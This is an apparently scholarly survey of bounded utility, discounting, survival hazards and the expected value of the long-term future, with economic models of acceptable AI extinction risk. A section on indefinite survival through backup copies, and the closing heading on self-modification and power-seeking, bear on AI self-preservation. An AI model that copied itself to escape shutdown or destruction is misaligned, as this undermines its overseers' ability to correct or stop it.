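An agent with a bounded utility function always has a finite expected utility. If every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, any probability-weighted average of those utilities is also between 0 and 1, however many outcomes there are. This holds even if the agent doesn't discount later steps. The St Petersburg and Pasadena games therefore can't arise in units of utility, and de Blanc's theorem doesn't apply.

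### Ceilings with and without discounting

A discounted sum of bounded rewards has a ceiling because late steps count for little, whatever happened before them. Instead, one can add up all rewards at full weight and let the utility of the total flatten out as it grows. An example is

u(X) = X/(X + 1,000)

where X is the undiscounted total. A total of 1,000 is worth 0.5, a total of 9,000 is worth 0.9, and no total is worth more than 1. Given the same total so far, a reward at step one million counts as much as a reward at step 1, but an agent that already has a lot gains little from any further reward.

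A utility function that flattens out towards a bound has a finite expectation even if a single reward can be arbitrarily large. Discounting doesn't guarantee this, because a discounted sum can still have an infinite expectation if the possible prizes grow fast enough. With the function above, a ticket for the St Petersburg game is worth about as much as a guaranteed 9.6 units.

But flattening doesn't solve the problems of infinite time. Earning 0.1 or 1 per step forever has a utility of 1 either way, so the agent still has no reason to start a project that would raise its income. An agent that can collect 1 − 1/t once, at any step t, still does better by waiting. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition would guarantee a best policy, but this function doesn't meet it, because a billion steps without reward followed by a reward of 1 at every step has a utility of 1, while going without reward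 forever has a utility of 0.

### Axioms that force a ceiling

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms allow unbounded utility if every gamble has finitely many possible outcomes, but not if gambles can have infinitely many. Kosonen (2022) explains why in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. If utility has no upper limit, there is an endless series of outcomes, each at least twice as good as the one before. Suppose gamble A gives a 1/2 chance of the first outcome, a 1/4 chance of the second and so on, so that its expected utility is infinite. Suppose also that B is a week's holiday and C is a day's holiday. The continuity axiom requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B, but any chance of A, however small, makes the mixture's expected utility infinite and so greater than B's. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that bounded utility also follows from Leonard Savage's theory, which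 derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

Russell and Isaacs start from one of Savage's axioms, the Sure Thing Principle, under which an option that is better than another in each of finitely many cases covering all the possibilities is better overall. Their Countable Sure Thing Principle extends this to an infinite list of cases. An agent with unbounded utility violates it. Like the agent in Casper's trap, it would pay $100 to swap the winnings from a St Petersburg ticket, whatever they are, for a new ticket. So the new ticket minus $100 is better in every case, but before the draw the two tickets are equally good, and paying $100 to swap them is a waste.

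Kosonen describes how someone could exploit this. Before the draw, the agent can pay $50 to keep its ticket and receive no further offers. It knows that if it doesn't pay, it will see the result and spend $100 on a swap. So it pays the $50, although it could have kept the ticket for nothing by declining both offers.

An agent that can commit to a policy in advance avoids the loss, but after the draw it has to turn down a swap it prefers. Arntzenius and colleagues blamed Eve's loss on her inability to bind herself, and one could say the same here. However, Russell and Isaacs point out that people who violate the ordinary axioms of expected utility also pay to avoid information and choose strategies that are sure to do worse. Anyone who uses such examples to defend the ordinary axioms needs a reason to ignore the examples when the list of outcomes is infinite. An older argument by Vann McGee,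 discussed in *Trust in Bayes*, is easier to resist because it takes infinitely many bets to produce a sure loss, while Kosonen's example takes only two decisions.

Another reply is that some gambles have no defined value. The essay *Utility need not be bounded* compares them to the sine function, which has no integral over the whole number line. Mathematicians don't respond by bounding the real numbers. The comparison is sound, but it doesn't help an agent that has to choose. If Wilkinson is right about the far future, every option open to us is a gamble of this kind.

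*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives an argument that doesn't assume expected utility. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for 10 years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by 10 and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living beyond that night.

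They show that any consistent ranking of such gambles must be either "reckless" or "timid". A reckless agent will give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of some much larger finite one. A timid agent will sometimes turn down any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility has no upper bound and timid if it has one. With u(X) = X/(X + 1,000) and X in years, the man accepts six trades and stops with a 99.4% chance of a million years, whereas an agent that values each year equally accepts all 50,000 trades.

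Recklessness has further costs, whether or not the agent maximises expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a reckless agent must break one of two very plausible rules:

- if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens, A is at least as good as B;
- if A is better than every possible outcome of B, A is better than B.

Given the first rule, a reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, to any finite good for sure.

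### The costs of being near the ceiling

The man who stopped after six trades would also refuse to trade a million years for 10⁸⁰ years if that lowered his chance of getting anything by 0.1%. A million years is worth 0.999001 to him, while a 99.9% chance of the highest possible utility, 1, is worth 0.999.

Beckstead and Thomas give a more ordinary example, with a fair coin. One option gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the first option has higher expected utility, because the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years. Kosonen describes moral versions in which, near the ceiling, the possibility of a second person getting a headache can outweigh an equally likely chance of vastly more happy lives. Utility that is also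 bounded below can produce a worse result, in which the chance of giving one more person a lollipop outweighs an equal chance of creating vast numbers of additional unhappy lives.

The claim that a small loss of probability matters when the prize is very large does not explain these refusals either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the prize is changed so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives in 99% of cases and 999 in the other 1%. This looks like a great improvement. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the larger number by 10 and reducing the smaller one by 1, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. An agent that prefers the original raffle to the final one has to reject at least one of these changes.

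The agent's choices also depend on how much good already exists elsewhere. Suppose utility is N/(N + 10 billion), where N is the number of happy lives there have ever been. The agent is 99% sure that N is a trillion, but thinks there is a 1% chance that historians are wrong and N is only a billion. It can either add a million happy lives if the historians are right or add 20,000 if they are wrong. An extra life adds about 8,400 times as much utility if N is a billion, so the agent prefers a 1% chance of adding 20,000 lives to a 99% chance of adding a million. Beckstead and Thomas object that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty can't become trivial because things went well in remote galaxies long ago.

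Kosonen proves that a ceiling on total welfare also conflicts with people's own interests. Suppose a million people can either have 1 unit of welfare each for sure or take a single coin toss that gives each of them 2.1 units or nothing. If they care only about expected welfare, they all prefer the toss. But with u(X) = X/(X + 1,000), the sure option is worth 0.999 and the toss only about 0.5. Kosonen shows that such conflicts also arise if the people are risk-averse themselves.

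An agent could avoid the dependence on distant galaxies by applying the ceiling only to the difference its own actions make. It would still refuse excellent gambles once that difference was large. Ceilings are easier to defend for some goods than for others. Beckstead and Thomas mention the view that extra years of one's own life eventually add little, although they doubt it, and they find a limit on the badness of suffering especially implausible. For a machine with a narrow job, a ceiling may sacrifice nothing its designers care about. The objections are much stronger for an agent meant to act on everyone's welfare.

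How serious these problems are in practice depends on how high the ceiling on utility is. If it is very high, a bounded agent treats most gambles as an unbounded one would, and a stranger can still get a lot of money from the agent by promising an enormous reward. If it is low, the agent will turn down good opportunities. The axioms require a ceiling but don't determine its height.

### Faster growth or survival

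Economists can estimate how close people are to such a ceiling from how much they pay to reduce their risk of death. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses this to ask what risk of extinction a planner should accept for faster economic growth from AI. The planner adds up everyone's utility over time, and extinction counts as 0. A year of life with consumption c has a utility of

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), or ū + ln c if θ = 1

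where θ measures risk aversion and ū sets how good life is compared with death. If θ is above 1, a year can never be worth more than ū, however much people consume. Log utility (θ = 1) has no ceiling.

Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. With today's consumption set to 1, today's utility is 6. At θ = 2, the utility function is then u(c) = 7 − 1/c, whose ceiling of 7 is only a sixth above today's level.

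In Jones's model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% a year with it, but AI also brings a one-off chance that everyone dies at the start. The planner discounts future years at 2% a year, half of which reflects ordinary mortality. The highest risk worth taking is 1 minus the ratio of the future's value without AI to its value with AI. For log utility, these values are 350 and 550, so the cutoff is 36%. The table shows Jones's results for higher risk aversion.

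| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The slides for a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), give the cutoff for θ = 2 or 3 as "2% or less", but the paper's figure for this case at θ = 2 is 4.9%.

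In a simpler version of the model, the risk depends on how long people use the AI. If each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, a planner with log utility runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk is again about one in three. At θ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If each year of use carries a 2% risk, even a planner with log utility doesn't use the AI.

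Infinite consumption makes little difference at θ = 2 because people are already close to the ceiling. The calculation is as follows.

1. If consumption becomes infinite at once, every year is worth 7. Discounted at 2%, the future is worth 7/0.02 = 350.
2. Without AI, each year falls short of 7 by 1/c. As consumption grows by 2% a year, this shortfall shrinks at about the same rate, so its discounted total is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25. The future is worth 350 − 25 = 325.
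3. The planner should therefore accept a risk of at most 1 − 325/350 = 1/14, or 7.1%.

With 10% growth, the total shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8.3, so growth at that rate captures two-thirds of what infinite consumption could add. With log utility, infinite consumption is infinitely good, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction to get it.

But a ceiling alone doesn't make the planner cautious. When θ = 1.01, utility is also bounded, but the ceiling is 106, nearly 18 times today's level, and the planner would accept a 93% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

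At θ = 2 or 3, halving mortality raises the cutoffs much more than infinite consumption does. If AI halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, the planner's overall discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. At θ = 2 with 10% growth, this raises the value of the future from about 342 to 458 and the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%. The ceiling on utility applies to each year of life, so living more years still adds value. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as being in the same units because both are chances of dying. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would call for lower cutoffs.

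Since each year's utility is bounded but the number of years isn't, the total is finite only because of discounting. Jones tests this by making the planner more patient, so that the overall discount rate is 0.55% at today's mortality and 0.05% if mortality halves. For infinite consumption at θ = 2, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91%. As the discount rate with AI approaches zero, total utility with AI grows without limit, and the planner accepts any extinction risk below 100%, even though each year's utility is bounded.

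### Extinction after a delay

In Jones's model, the danger passes at once. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also considers dangers that come later. An AI system in control of the economy might start with good goals and fail to correct them as circumstances change, or rapid growth might have harmful side effects that build up. In the paper's main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and θ is 1.5. The table compares the highest risk the planner would accept in this case with the limit for log utility.

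| Form of the risk | Limit with log utility | Limit at θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate extinction | 45% | 0.28% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | after at least 42 years | after at least 196 years |
| Possible extinction after 50 years, with a 0.003% immediate risk | any probability | 1.2% |
| Yearly risk that rises with consumption up to a maximum | maximum of 1.7% | maximum of 0.009% |

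If the yearly risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, without any maximum, the planner at θ = 1.5 essentially never accepts it.

These limits are far lower than Jones's, mainly because Growiec and Prettner assume people are already much closer to maximum utility. They set utility to zero at the level of consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. At θ = 1.5, today's utility is then 99.5% of the maximum, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. If they used Jones's value of life and kept their other numbers, the limit on the risk of immediate extinction would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. Their conclusion that AI has to be almost perfectly safe therefore depends heavily on this choice.

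Their estimates of what safety is worth are more robust. Even with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80%. The same planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction if the only alternative were to go without the AI. At 30% growth, the future is worth so much that it justifies both taking the risk to get the AI and giving up consumption to make it safe.

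A more patient planner accepts a higher risk of extinction if utility is unbounded, but a lower one if it is bounded. As the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 45% to 88% with log utility, which is unbounded, but falls from 0.28% to 0.08% with bounded utility (θ = 1.5). With log utility, faster growth keeps adding value however rich people become, so a patient planner cares most about growth. Bounded utility eventually gets close to its ceiling at either growth rate, so survival matters more to a patient planner than faster growth.

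If θ is below 1, the total can become infinite. At θ = 0.7, utility eventually grows at 30% of the rate of consumption, or 9% a year when consumption grows by 30%. A discount rate of 3% is too low to offset this, so the future with AI has infinite value and the planner accepts any risk of immediate extinction short of certainty. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the future without AI also has infinite value, so the totals no longer rank the two futures. If AI were certain to cause extinction at some date, however distant, the future with AI would have a finite value, and a planner with the 0.2% discount rate would always reject it.

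## The chance of survival as a discount rate

Half of the discount rate in Jones's main example reflects ordinary mortality, since a year counts for less if people may not live to see it. The chance of survival could in principle account for the whole rate. The future would then have a finite value because of the risk of not surviving, even for an agent with no preference for earlier rewards.

### A constant hazard

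The hazard rate is the chance that an agent or civilisation perishes in a given period, if it has survived until then. Suppose this rate is h in every period, and the agent collects a reward at the start of each one. It gives all rewards equal weight, but it has only a 1 − h chance of collecting the second, a (1 − h)² chance of collecting the third, and so on. Its expected total is

r₁ + (1 − h)r₂ + (1 − h)²r₃ + …

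Fedus and colleagues point out that every policy has the same value for an agent that discounts future rewards by γ as for an agent that doesn't discount but has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. A constant chance h of dying at each step therefore gives the standard discounted sum with γ = 1 − h.

If every reward is 1, the expected total is the expected number of periods, 1/h. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the expected lifetime is 1,000 years. The chance of lasting that long is about 37%, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000.

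The two agents are equivalent only if they value rewards in proportion to their sum. With the bounded utility X/(X + 1,000), where X is the total reward, a guaranteed total of 1,000 is worth 0.5. A random lifetime averaging 1,000 years, with a reward of 1 per year, is worth only about 0.40, because long lives add less utility than short ones lose.

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, compare how different fields explain discounting, and they consider hazards the most important source. Evolutionary biologists derive an organism's discount rate from its death rate and the growth of its population. For a single reward, Tannira and Bettencourt recommend waiting as long as it grows faster than the discount rate. If a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount each year, and the hazard is 5% a year, the best time to collect is year 20, when its yearly growth has fallen to 5%.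 But they report that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those measured in people and animals.

### Extinction as an ethical reason to discount

Economists use discount rates to judge policies that affect later generations. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, distinguish discounting consumption from discounting welfare. If future people are richer, an extra dollar will do them less good, which is a fairly uncontroversial reason to discount their consumption. Discounting their welfare means giving a life less weight because it starts later. At 2% a year, a life that begins in 35 years counts half as much as an identical life that begins now. The economist Frank Ramsey called this practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and Chichilnisky and colleagues find it very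 hard to think of a serious ethical argument for it.

They accept one reason to give later generations less weight: those generations may never exist. The Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2007 report on climate change, took the same position. The 2020 paper derives this position from a thought experiment in which an impartial benefactor has an equal chance of becoming anyone who will ever live and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

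With infinitely many people, no lottery can give everyone the same chance, because the chances must add up to 1. Equal chances above zero add up to infinity, and chances of zero add up to zero. Chichilnisky and colleagues therefore give each person a chance p on the condition that the person's generation comes into existence. If generation t exists with probability S(t), each of its members has an overall chance of p · S(t). For these chances to add up to 1, p must be 1 divided by the expected number of people who will ever live, so the lottery exists only if that number is finite. If each person's utility is also bounded above and below, the result is a finite expected total that weights each generation's welfare by its chance of existing.

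The argument assumes, but doesn't prove, that the expected population is finite. To support this assumption, Chichilnisky and colleagues list dangers that humanity can't eliminate, such as the brightening sun, asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts. Most of these threaten a single planet, so they would be much less dangerous to a civilisation spread over many stars.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out whose death should affect the discount factor. A purely selfish person who faces a yearly extinction risk M and a personal death risk m has a discount factor of (1 − M)(1 − m), and has no reason to distinguish the two risks. Someone who cares equally about all descendants can offset personal mortality by having children. If births exactly replace deaths, only extinction risk affects the discount factor, which is then 1 − M.

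### When the survival sum is infinite

Under a changing hazard, the chance S(t) of surviving t periods is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ). The expected total of a constant reward of 1 per period is 1 + S(1) + S(2) + …, which is finite if the hazard stays above some fixed positive level but may be infinite if the hazard falls towards zero.

| Hazard in year t | Chance of surviving t years | Chance of surviving forever | Expected years |
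|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999ᵗ | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2/(t + 2) | 2/((t + 1)(t + 2)) | 0 | 2 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(t + 1) | 0 | infinite |
| 1/(t + 1)² | (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)) | 1/2 | infinite |

In the last row, the hazard is 25% in the first year, 11% in the second and about 6% in the third. It falls so fast that the agent has a 50% chance of surviving forever. In the row above, the agent is certain to perish eventually, but its survival chances are the harmonic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, whose sum is infinite. The second row gives Hutter's quadratic weights, apart from a constant factor of 2, so an undiscounted agent with this hazard ranks policies exactly as his agent does. In general, if the hazard is close to c/t for large t, survival falls roughly like 1/tᶜ, and the expected total is finite only if c is greater than 1.

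The total can also be infinite under a constant hazard if value grows fast enough to offset it. If the annual extinction risk is M and population grows by a fraction n each year, Growiec and Prettner's sum is finite only if (1 − M)(1 + n) is below 1. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, population growth of just over 0.1% a year makes the sum infinite. They acknowledge that very low extinction risks may violate the condition, but expect other reasons for discounting to restore it. A planner who accepts extinction as the only reason to discount can't rely on those other reasons.

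*The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler, 2018) gives similar figures per century. Growth of only 11% per century cancels a 10% extinction risk per century, and doubling every century cancels even a 50% risk. The world's population has more than tripled over the last century. If growth and risk cancel exactly, every century adds the same expected number of people, forever.

The speed of light rules out such growth in the long run. Cubic growth remains possible, but a constant hazard, like any constant discount factor, outweighs it, so the expected total is finite, though it can be enormous. If value grows with the cube of the year's number and the hazard is 0.1% a year, the expected total is about 6 trillion times the first year's value. But if the hazard falls far enough over time, the total becomes infinite even with cubic growth. If the chance of surviving to year t falls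 like 1/tᶜ, the total is finite only if c is greater than 4.

### A constant hazard of unknown size

Nobody knows the hazard that humanity faces, or that a new kind of machine will face. Even if it never changes, uncertainty about its size can make the expected total infinite. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered a constant hazard λ whose value is unknown, with a probability density of (1/k)e^(−λ/k). This is an exponential prior with mean k, which makes small hazards more likely than large ones. An agent with a known hazard λ survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over the prior gives

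S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic weight, whose sum is infinite. The table compares a known hazard of 0.1% a year with an uncertain one that has the same mean.

| Time in years | Survival, known hazard | Survival, uncertain hazard | Expected years so far, known | Expected years so far, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 50% | 632 | 693 |
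| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 9.1% | 1,000 | 2,398 |
| 1 million | about 10^−434 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 6,909 |
| 1 billion | practically 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000 | 13,816 |

Every value of λ above zero gives a finite expected lifetime of 1/λ years. But 1/λ grows without bound as λ approaches zero, and the density doesn't shrink there, so the average of these lifetimes is infinite.

Other priors with the same mean hazard give different results. For gamma priors, which include the exponential, Tannira and Bettencourt give the chance of surviving to time t as (1 + mt/n)^(−n), where m is the mean hazard and n is a shape parameter. A larger n means less uncertainty about the hazard. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) uses the same family to discount rewards in control tasks that may end at a random time. Integrating the survival chance over time gives an expected lifetime of n/((n − 1)m) if n is above 1, and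 infinity otherwise. At a mean hazard of 0.1% a year, the expected lifetime is 2,000 years for n = 2, 11,000 years for n = 1.1, and infinite for n = 1, the exponential prior.

Whether the total is finite therefore depends on how much probability the agent gives to hazards close to zero. The agent can hardly settle this from evidence, because a few thousand years of survival would be almost equally likely with a yearly hazard of one in a million or one in a billion. Assuming a minimum hazard would make the total finite. For example, if λ is equally likely to be anything between one in a million and 0.2% a year, the expected lifetime is about 3,800 years.

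The expected total in Sozou's case also grows much more slowly than it does under a hazard that falls like 1/t². It grows only with the logarithm of time, so an agent that ignored everything after 10^100 years would expect a total of only about 223,000 years. Any physically plausible cutoff gives a manageable total, although that total depends on the cutoff.

Uncertain hazards are a common justification for hyperbolic discounting, but they don't justify the broken plans that often go with it. An agent that has survived for s years has evidence that its hazard is low. By Bayes' rule, its exponential prior with mean k becomes one with mean k/(1 + ks), so after 1,000 years an expected hazard of 0.1% a year has fallen to 0.05%. If S(t) is the agent's initial chance of surviving to year t, its chance once it has reached year s is S(t)/S(s). Its weights on all later rewards have therefore changed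 by the same factor, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. In their example with $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, an agent with k = 1 per day that is still alive on day 30 values the later prize at 110 × 31/32, or about $107, so it waits as planned. An agent reverses its plans only if it returns to its original prior each day.

Fedus and colleagues used a small simulation to test whether it helps to match discount weights to an uncertain hazard. The agent chose among paths, where the ith path was i² steps long and ended in a reward of i. A hidden hazard, drawn anew for each attempt from an exponential prior with a mean of 0.05, could kill the agent on the way. An agent using hyperbolic weights with the right k predicted the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, while the error with any single γ was at least 0.566. When the true hazards came from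 a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent's advantage almost vanished, with an error of 0.235 against 0.266 for the best γ. The total value was always finite because every path ends.

### Survival through copies

An agent might also lower its own hazard by making backups. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, start with an entity that has a fixed chance μ of destruction in each period, and is therefore certain to perish in the end. If it keeps N copies in different places, with independent risks, and quickly replaces any that it loses, all of them perish in the same period with probability μᴺ. With N(t) copies in period t, the chance of surviving forever is

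(1 − μ^N(1))(1 − μ^N(2))(1 − μ^N(3))…

which is above zero exactly if the terms μ^N(t) have a finite sum. No fixed number of copies is enough, because the same chance of total loss then recurs forever. Adding one copy per period is more than enough. If μ is 10% and the entity starts with a single copy, it has an 89% chance of surviving forever.

The number of copies can also grow much more slowly. Let N(t) be the logarithm of t to base a. Then μ^N(t) equals t^(logₐ μ). If a lies between 1 and 1/μ, the exponent is below −1 and the terms have a finite sum, like the power weights. At μ = 10% and a = 5, the entity needs about 9 copies by period one million and 13 by period one billion. Base 10 would be slightly too slow, because the chance of total loss would be exactly 1/t, which has an infinite sum. If the hazard of each copy falls like 1/t, a single backup is enough, because the chance of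 losing both copies falls like 1/t².

A small, slowly growing number of copies can thus turn a finite expected lifetime into an infinite one. The entity can keep that number growing because it deliberately controls its copies, whereas Wilkinson's settlements multiply and die out at random.

The result depends on how independent the risks are. Sandberg and Armstrong allow for some correlation. If a fixed fraction of the copies always share the same fate, logarithmic growth in their number is still enough. But they expect that dangers common to all copies would soon become the main risk. A fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies could destroy them all. Several independent systems would reduce this danger, but outside threats would remain. If a common danger has a constant one-in-a-million chance of destroying every copy in each period, the expected lifetime is at most a million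 periods, however many copies there are. Physics also limits the scheme, because the universe's accelerating expansion eventually stops the supply of new material, and matter that can store information may not last forever.

### Hazards that the agent can change

An agent that can make copies of itself or take other precautions can change its risk of destruction, but it can't take account of this influence if its designers represent the risk with a fixed γ. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step at a 1% risk of breaking down, and could earn 1.1 per step by running faster at a 2% risk. Running slowly is worth 1/0.01 = 100, and running fast is worth 1.1/0.02 = 55. With γ fixed at 0.99, however, the values appear to be 100 and 110, so the machine runs fast. Designers can also count the risk twice. If the model of the environment already includes a 1% chance of a breakdown, and γ = 0.99 is meant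 to represent the same breakdowns, running slowly appears to be worth only about 50.

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) make the chance of continuing, α(s, a), depend on the agent's situation s and action a. They multiply both the immediate reward and the discount factor by this chance, so a dangerous action reduces the value of everything that comes after it.

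The zero point of the reward scale therefore matters. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the agent's choices when γ is fixed and the future is endless, but it reverses them in the example with real breakdowns. Slow running is then worth 0 and fast running is worth 0.1/0.02 = 5. Milosevic and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to adding a survival bonus. Designers therefore have to decide how good it is to keep running compared with having stopped, much as Jones had to decide how good life is compared with death.

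They applied the method to a simulated human body with 90 muscles, in which exceeding limits on joint torque or speed reduced the chance of continuing. The reward was 1 minus effort, so the constant 1 already served as the survival bonus. One version matched the most realistic gait of an established method and reached its best result after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the established method. "Survival" here is a training device, since the simulated body doesn't die. The method also keeps an ordinary γ below 1, which limits the total even if the agent removes every danger.

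The same issue arises in models of extinction. Chichilnisky and colleagues assume that human action has a negligible effect on the background hazard. This is reasonable for gamma-ray bursts, but they also say that badly managed climate change could hasten extinction. If a policy permanently halves a hazard of 0.1% a year, the expected future grows from 1,000 to 2,000 years, but a planner who keeps the discount factor at 0.999 counts none of this gain.

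The "paradox" in Growiec and Prettner's title concerns people's response to such dangers. When people believe that extinction is more likely, they discount the future more, and long-term investments look less attractive. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a benefit in 100 years has a weight of 0.90, while at 2% a year its weight is 0.13. Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent extinction, which makes the danger worse. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, but that exception covers the most important case, because lowering the risk is the purpose of prevention. Their argument is more convincing for projects that don't affect the danger, and for prevention that takes so long that people may not survive to benefit from it.

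Ng (2016) also holds that only uncertainty about whether future welfare will exist can justify discounting it, and puts the appropriate rate at 0.01% a year or less. Ng finds that a higher chance of extinction can raise or lower our willingness to reduce that chance. The intuition for why it might lower our willingness is that someone whose house is likely to burn down has less reason to spend money decorating it.

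### Lasting danger and the value of prevention

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad calculates the expected value of the future in a simple model that Ord devised. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and humanity faces the same extinction risk r in each century. The expected value is v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if the risk is 20% and 999v if it is 0.1%.

To find the value of reducing the risk in this century alone, suppose first that humanity is certain to survive it. The value of this century and everything after it is then v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. If this century's risk is r₁, the expected value is (1 − r₁)v/r. Cutting r₁ from r to (1 − f)r raises the chance of survival by fr, so the gain is

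fr · v/r = fv.

The size of the risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century. Halving the larger risk is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter on average. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century. A reduction of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if it starts at 0.2%, but only 0.005v if it starts at 20%.

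Thorstad also considers a future in which each century is more valuable than the last. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Value of century N | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Nv | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| N²v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5 million v |

Growth can make prevention enormously valuable, but only if the lasting risk is low. Reducing the risk in every century is worth more than reducing it in just one, but the value is still not enormous when the risk is high. At r = 20%, reducing the risk in all centuries by a tenth is worth about 0.56v, and reducing it by 90% is worth 45v. Removing all extinction risk forever would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it.

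The best reply, which Thorstad discusses, is that the danger may be temporary. Advanced technology has made this period unusually dangerous, but if humanity learns to control it, the risk might drop to a low level and stay there. Sittler considers a case where the risk is 10% per century for a thousand years and 0.1% thereafter. Eliminating this century's risk then adds about 39 centuries to the expected future, compared with the one century it would add if the risk were constant. The gain depends on how soon the danger ends. If the danger lasted 5,000 years instead, the gain would be only about 1.6 centuries, because humanity would probably not survive to reach the safe period.

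There are reasons to expect the risk to fall. If a few causes such as pandemics and major wars account for most of it, then a civilisation that has survived for a thousand centuries has probably dealt with them. Settlements around different stars would also protect one another from local disasters, just as independent copies do. But Sittler describes Bostrom's image of an urn from which humanity keeps drawing new technologies, any of which might be fatal. If reaching technological maturity required 500 inventions that each carried an independent 1% risk of extinction, the chance of getting there would be less than 1%. Thorstad thinks the claim that the danger will soon pass is poorly supported. Very high confidence in either view seems unjustified, but even a modest probability of a short danger followed by a long safe period makes prevention worth far more than one century.

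Thorstad's formula still gives a finite value for cutting this century's risk by a fraction f when the constant risk r is unknown. The cut is worth fv at every possible r, and so fv on average, even under a prior that makes the expected value of the whole future infinite. An agent that compares the expected totals with and without the cut can't detect this gain, because both totals are infinite. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, however, has a value proportional to 1/r, and the average of 1/r can be infinite.

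### How much caution an infinite future demands

Ng (1991), in *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, asks how much weight to give survival when judging measures that might destroy us, such as nuclear power or genetic engineering. The answer depends on whether the expected welfare of the future is finite or infinite. If it equals 1,000 years of the world's present welfare, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of about nine hours of that welfare, which a moderate benefit could outweigh. If it equals a billion years, the same risk means an expected loss of 1,000 years. If it is infinite, the expected loss is also infinite, because a small fraction of infinity is still infinite, so no finite gain can justify any added risk.

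An agent is this cautious only if it counts what the risk takes away. An agent that just compares expected totals would be indifferent, because both totals are infinite. An infinite gain from taking the risk can produce the opposite extreme. Jones's planner with log utility, for example, accepts any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

Ng concludes that we should be very cautious but not extremely cautious. Limits on population and average welfare suggest that expected welfare is finite. The possibility of transforming ourselves, perhaps by genetic engineering, would increase it tremendously but leave it finite. These limits cap the welfare of any one year, but the total is finite only if the expected number of years is also finite. A falling hazard, an uncertain hazard or a growing set of copies could each make that number infinite.

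## Self-modification, power-seeking and exploration in discounted agents

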